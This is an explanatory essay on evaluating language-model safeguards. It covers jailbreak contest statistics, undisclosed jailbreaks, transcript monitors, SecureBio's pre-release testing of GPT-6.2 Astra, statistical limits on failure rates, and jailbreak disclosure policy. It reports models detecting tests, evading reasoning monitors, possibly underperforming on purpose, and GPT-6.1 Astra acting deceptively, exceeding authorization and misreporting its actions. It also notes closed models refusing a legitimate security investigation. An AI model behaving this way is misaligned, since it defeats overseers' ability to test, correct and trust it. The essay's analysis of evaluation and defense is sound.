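Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests, for which it has paid more than $1 million in prizes. When it runs those attacks on a new model, the developer may already have trained against similar ones. The contests are a harder test because contestants can adapt their attacks. In the November 16 to 27 contest, break rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

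Contestants also differ widely in skill, which an average doesn't show. In one set of the tracker's contest figures, covering 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Only 1,179 people had any success, averaging about 133 breaks each. A developer worried about a few skilled attackers would learn more from the best contestants' success rates than from the overall rate.

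These per-attempt rates are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks against GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Gray Swan counts one successful answer as a break, whereas FAR.AI counted an attack as universal only if it worked on at least 54 of 72 goals. Which measure matters more depends on the attacker. Someone who wants help with a long project needs an attack that works reliably, but someone missing a single piece of information might need only one break.

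### Jailbreaks whose methods stay secret

In July 2026 Pliny, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, publicly claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld the method. Withholding an attack that still works is reasonable because anyone could copy it, but it prevents outsiders from trying the attack on new requests, counting how often it fails or checking whether it still works after an update. Even a genuine example of a harmful answer would show only that the model had failed once. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed the claim.

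A claimant could have a secret method checked by showing it confidentially to the developer or a government tester, who could choose new requests and measure the success rate. For its leaderboard, FAR.AI similarly gave the developers an unredacted report before publication and offered it to governments and established researchers. Readers of the public version still have to trust FAR.AI, but they can see its definition of success, its sample sizes and its judge's error rates.

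In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Claude Fable 5 because of a reported jailbreak. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that the government's letter did not explain its concern in detail and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique helped find a few minor, known software flaws, and said that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

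By Anthropic's account, the safeguard's failure was narrow and gave an attacker little new help. Outsiders could not test either claim without the method. The security company F5 (2026) reports that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so the order in practice shut down Fable 5 and a second model for everyone. The government lifted the order after 18 days.

Anthropic then added a filter. By the company's own figures, it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of tests, though it also flags some legitimate programming requests. That result is strong evidence that the filter stops this technique, but it doesn't show how well the filter would block a variant designed to avoid it.

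Another dispute was unresolved in December. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a security researcher's complaint that ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's chatbots still worked after the researcher described them in July, and that the company did not answer emails about them. The researcher had worked with SEI CERT, a long-established computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, which makes the complaint more credible. Nothing indicates that it concerns the same jailbreak as Pliny's claim, so it doesn't confirm that claim.

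### Why Adam Gleave became less pessimistic

Gleave worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and for most of that time doubted that anyone would solve it. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Gleave says defenders now seem to have the advantage on one problem, preventing language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over many turns.

The main reason is that such an attack has to keep working for a long time. An attacker needs only one wrong output to fool an image classifier, but to get detailed help with a weapon, they need the model to understand the harmful request and keep cooperating through thousands of words without any monitor noticing. The better the model understands what it is helping with, the more evidence there is for a monitor to find.

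That evidence is especially clear in the model's reasoning. Gleave says that even after a successful jailbreak, "it's really hard to get it to shut up about the evil thing" it is about to do. With only one layer of defense, Gleave would choose a monitor that reads the whole transcript, and would require the model to reason before answering. The second layer would be training the model to reason about whether to refuse, which improves its decision and gives the monitor clearer text to read. Timm and colleagues add that developers don't have to train private reasoning to follow a user's instructions about style, so attackers may find that reasoning harder to disguise.

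A language model helping with a weapon usually produces text that a monitoring model can recognize as dangerous, whereas KataGo's own evaluations showed almost no sign of the trap. This difference is smaller for short requests, where the monitor has less text to check, and it depends on developers keeping the model's reasoning readable.

The evidence so far also supports a more modest conclusion than Gleave's. FAR.AI's strongest results come from static attacks, and AISI's program eventually got past one of the best filters. Davies, speaking several months before Gleave's interview, expected attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods and thought the problem was far from solved. But Gleave's and Davies's views are compatible if defenders can make attacks slow and expensive without making them impossible.

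Gleave remains pessimistic about safeguarding knowledge that has both good and bad uses. After OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI had to use an open-weight model for part of its investigation because closed models refused to help. A monitor can detect that a conversation is about breaking into computers but often can't determine whether the user is attacking or defending a system.

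The argument also doesn't cover open-weight models, which users can run without a monitor. Gleave expects that if every US developer adopted the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to these models, most of which come from China. Possible defenses include removing dangerous material from the training data and making refusals harder to train away. OpenAI filtered the training data for its open-weight release gpt-oss, but Gleave says most developers are reluctant to experiment with the most expensive stage of training.

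## How safety reports turn failed attacks into claims of safety

When developers release a leading language model, they usually publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities, its safeguards and how they tested both. Much of the evidence in a system card is failed attacks and harmful requests that the model refused. Readers have to decide whether those results justify the developer's claims of safety.

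Some safety claims go further than testing can support. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) introduced Fable 5 as a model "made safe for general use". Within days, the US government restricted access to it because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later version, Fable 5.1, refers to safeguards that "prevent it from performing certain tasks" in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Taken literally, that claim covers every possible input, but testers can try only some of them.

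Such claims can affect who gets access to a model. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable's safeguards allow the company to offer it to everyone.

### From a test of GPT-6.2 Astra to its release

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra. It rated the model High for biological and chemical capabilities, and its rules require strong safeguards before a model with that rating is released. OpenAI also wrote that it had applied its "strongest safeguards yet". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes both statements in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a detailed commentary on the card.

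The release therefore relied on the claim that these safeguards stop people from using the model for biological misuse. SecureBio, an independent evaluator, tested part of that claim beforehand. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) makes it possible to follow the evidence step by step:

1. SecureBio had 18 days, from October 26 to November 13. OpenAI supplied several versions of the model. Some had all the safeguards of the public product. Another had its biological filters switched off, so only the model's own training could make it refuse. A "railfree" version had no biological safeguards at all.
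2. SecureBio measured what the model could do. Without filters, it scored about 61% on a test of virology knowledge, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The railfree version scored 69.8% on a benchmark in which an agent tries to evade the screening that companies use to catch dangerous DNA orders.
3. SecureBio counted refusals on the screening benchmark. The versions with full safeguards refused every request. The version without filters refused only 2.1%, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them.
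4. SecureBio told OpenAI, which sent an updated version. This one refused every request even without filters.
5. OpenAI released the model with its full safeguards.

Switching off the filters gave the most useful result because it exposed a weakness in the model. With full safeguards, the refusal rate was 100% both before and after the repair, so a tester who saw only the finished product would have missed the weakness. It mattered because an attacker might get past the filters. If a disguise fooled the filters 1% of the time, the original model would have helped in nearly all of those cases, while the repaired model would help only if the disguise fooled it too.

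The perfect refusal rates are weaker evidence than they look, because they were measured on the benchmark's own requests. An adaptive attacker would keep changing the wording. A search that did this often succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even though the model had resisted every fixed attack.

SecureBio also checked the repair on the same benchmark that had exposed the problem. The result could reflect a general improvement or a narrow one that covers little beyond this task. KataGo's defenders repeatedly trained it to beat a known attack and then saw it lose to a variant. A second benchmark that OpenAI did not know about would have been a harder test.

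The released product can also differ from the tested one. Developers update their filters and may relax them for approved users. SecureBio points out that either a jailbreak or a trusted-access program could remove the filters' protection, leaving only the model's own refusals.

A good result for one model may not hold for its successor either. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, its previous flagship, as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. It based this on offline tests, attacks by its own staff and outsiders, automated attacks, and checks that old jailbreaks no longer worked. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But when OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, it found that jailbreak resistance had fallen, and it had to adjust when the models refuse high-risk requests.

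### How rare could a failure be?

Testers who see no failures can still calculate how high the failure rate might be. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, as in the earlier calculation for 50 games of Go. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

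upper limit ≈ 3/n

The table shows what this implies for a million uses.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that rate would produce in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A developer who has run 1,000 trials without a failure can't rule out 3,000 failures in a million uses, though the true number could be far lower, even zero. Ruling out more than one failure in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure. These figures apply only to requests like those in the test, so if the test consisted of harmful requests, the million uses are a million harmful requests.

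The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If a tester sends 50 requests 20 times each, and each request either always works or always fails, the 1,000 trials contain only 50 independent results. The upper limit is then about 6% instead of 0.3%. A judge that misses a quarter of the successful attacks would also raise the limit, from 0.3% to 0.4% for 1,000 independent trials.

### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

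In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones and colleagues try to get more information out of a limited test. They estimate the probability that each request will produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it did. For a particular harmful text, they can calculate the probability from those the model gives to each successive word fragment, even if the model would almost never write that text. For a broader kind of behavior, they sample many answers to the same request.

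Some requests in the sample are much riskier than others, and the riskiest ones follow a pattern that can be extrapolated. The method has three steps:

1. Convert each request's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
2. Fit a straight line to the highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of requests that exceed it.
3. Extend the line to estimate the riskiest request in a much larger number.

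Suppose a developer tests 1,000 requests. About 1 in 100 has at least a one-in-a-billion chance (10<sup>−9</sup>) of producing a harmful answer, and about 1 in 1,000 has at least a one-in-a-million chance (10<sup>−6</sup>). The exponent shrinks by a third, from 9 to 6. On the fitted line, it shrinks by a third again each time the number of requests grows tenfold, so the next step is from 6 to 4.

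| Number of requests | Chance that the riskiest one produces a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | About 1 in 60 |

In this example, the developer would almost certainly see no harmful answers in 1,000 trials, yet a million requests would probably include one with a substantial chance of producing a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on up to 1,000 times as many requests as the forecasts were based on. The forecasts were usually within a factor of ten of the correct probability, which is accurate enough to warn a developer about a coming problem but not to certify that a model is safe.

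Neither method covers an attacker who chooses the inputs. The 3/n limit applies to the average request of the tested kind, and the forecast applies to the riskiest of many such requests. Both assume that future requests will come from the same source as the tested ones. An attacker can write a request that ordinary users would not produce in a trillion tries, and such a request would have almost no effect on either estimate. For example, large rings rarely matter in ordinary games of Go, but the adversary that beat KataGo created one in nearly every game.

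Testers can reduce this problem by drawing requests from an attacking model instead of ordinary users. Jones and colleagues also applied their forecasts to automated red teaming. Such a forecast can estimate what more attempts by the same attacker would achieve, but it may not apply to a better attacker, which would draw from a different set of requests.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model's test results can be misleading, even without an outside attacker, if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than GPT-6 Astra. The new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

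A model that recognizes a safety test might refuse requests it would accept from a real user. It might also hide a dangerous ability by answering badly on purpose. Mowshowitz worries that this may explain GPT-6.2 Astra's slightly lower scores on some biological tests, though those scores could also be accurate.

Trying more inputs helps against an outside attacker, who exploits inputs that the testers have not tried. More trials do not help much if the model can distinguish all of them from real use, because even a million trials without a failure would mainly show how the model behaves when it detects a test. KataGo's testers did not have this problem, since the frozen program played the same way whether or not a game was part of an experiment.

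A model may show signs of recognizing a test without changing its behavior. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues the goals its developer and users intend. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. His argument is plausible, but showing that it is right would take evidence that recognition affected the scores, such as a comparison with tests the model did not recognize.

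When a separate filter blocks a dangerous request, it does so whether or not the main model treats the request as a test, so test awareness affects the filter's results less than it affects the model's own refusals.

### Testing with and without safeguards

SecureBio could find the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra because OpenAI had supplied versions with some safeguards removed. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from FAR.AI, argues for publishing results from tests both with and without safeguards. Testing without them shows how much harm a model could do if the safeguards failed, while testing with them, including attacks on them, shows how likely that failure is.

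FAR.AI illustrated this with four models from 2024. It measured their knowledge of chemistry relevant to weapons, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
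| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o was far more willing to help than o1, but a knowledge test alone could not distinguish the two. If models were tested only on refusals, o1 would look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though it knew more and would be more useful to anyone who got past its refusals. FAR.AI had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so it tested their knowledge with questions mild enough not to trigger the safeguards. The results are therefore rough estimates of what the models could do.

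GovAI, an AI policy research organization, proposes a fuller standard in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (2026). Developers would report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, and how often the safeguards block harmless requests. They would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs after a bypass.

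Two other recommendations address gaps in the GPT-6.2 Astra example. GovAI wants a separate assessment of each major way a developer offers a model, since a company may apply different safeguards to approved researchers than to the public. It also wants developers to explain how they reassess their safeguards when someone finds a new weakness. The required safeguards would get stronger as a model becomes more helpful for biological misuse.

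The standard is incomplete, as GovAI acknowledges. Current tests focus on the model and cover account monitoring and access controls less. GovAI sketches a way to combine all these into "safeguard levels", which would indicate what kinds of attacker a deployment can withstand. But shared benchmarks give developers a fixed target to train for, so a deployment with a good score would still need to be tested against attacks designed after its safeguards were finished.

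### How serious is a jailbreak?

A system card that reports "one jailbreak found" could be describing a trick that produces mild profanity or one that produces working cyberattacks. After Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, running from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). It scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
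- how many different targets or tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique

The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix, but may not lower it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

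If a jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new, it gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. The flaw became public in December 2021. Before any other tool could detect it, a jailbreak that made a model find it would have been serious. Today the same output would get CJS-0, because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

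Under this rule, the rating depends on a judgment that people may dispute. By Anthropic's account, the jailbreak behind the restriction on Fable 5 gave attackers little new help, so it would probably get CJS-0. A reviewer who thought the jailbreak could be used to find more serious flaws would rate it higher. The scale would make clear where they differ, but someone would still have to test the jailbreak on new targets to settle the disagreement.

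In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a similar rating system. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. The proposed system rates jailbreaks by what they let an attacker do, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. If developers adopt a common scale, readers could compare their reports more easily. The scale can rate only jailbreaks that people have found, so a report with no serious ratings may still describe a model that nobody has attacked very hard.

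### Who can check the claims?

Outside researchers could look for attacks that a developer missed, but *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that current rules discourage them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants must sign nondisclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, unless it consents to publication. It's also unclear whether participants may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

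The company that receives a report also decides how serious it is, often by criteria it doesn't publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this gives developers a reason to understate the problem, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks. Other developers, including Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta, exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

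These rules make the public record harder to interpret. If nobody has published a serious jailbreak of a model, the model may be robust, or the people who broke it may have agreed not to discuss it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that developers have a good reason for some secrecy, because publishing a working jailbreak before a fix would help attackers. They propose limiting the secrecy to a fixed period and allowing researchers to inform governments and other affected developers during that time. In the longer run, they want an independent organization to receive reports, grade them and coordinate fixes. Carnegie Mellon's CERT/CC has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for developers, so Gleave has a professional interest in more outside testing.

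Google says reporting programs are a poor fit for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It directs users to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on a few examples. Even if a fix takes a long time, the developer needs to know about the jailbreak, and a feedback button has no place to explain how it works.

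Anthropic has done part of what the critics want. After the government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic opened an unpaid program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can submit a report without signing a nondisclosure agreement, publish it once they and Anthropic agree on the timing, and inform other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the same arrangement for biological and chemical jailbreaks.

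Developers also dispute some of the jailbreaks that researchers report. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that Anthropic concluded some of a researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5, and said the rest contained only general information that was already public. Both explanations are plausible, since people sometimes misidentify models and jailbroken answers are often less useful than they look. But Anthropic was judging a claim about its own product, and an independent grader's verdict would have been easier to trust.

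### The release that OpenAI canceled

Imperfect tests can still stop a release. According to *GPT-6.1 Astra Pulled Over Deceptive AI Behavior* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI canceled the model's October launch on September 28, 2026, after its own tests found that the model had acted deceptively, done things without the user's permission and given inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model did not meet the company's standards for staying within its task and authorization and for reporting its actions openly.

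This decision did not require a complete set of tests, because one confirmed problem can be enough to hold back a model even if the testers missed many others. Canceling the launch of a flagship model is expensive, so the decision is also some evidence that developers don't run these tests only for show.

A clean result is harder to use because its value depends on how likely the tests were to find a problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model has a serious weakness. If the tests would find such a weakness 90% of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 9%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, a pass lowers it to about 44%. The behavior that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra appeared without an outside attacker, and OpenAI's tests may be quite good at finding behavior of that kind. Testing a model against old jailbreaks is probably a much worse way to predict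 whether someone will invent a new one.

Repeated testing can also let an unsafe model through. If tests catch 80% of unsafe models and their results are independent, a developer who submits three unsafe versions in a row has a 49% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup>). The chance is higher if the developer adjusts each version to pass the tests that the last one failed.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra. The company reported that the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This may be much less serious than the problem that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, but both concern whether the model reports its work accurately. To judge how much had improved, outsiders would need results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, preferably including some OpenAI had not used while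 fixing the problem.
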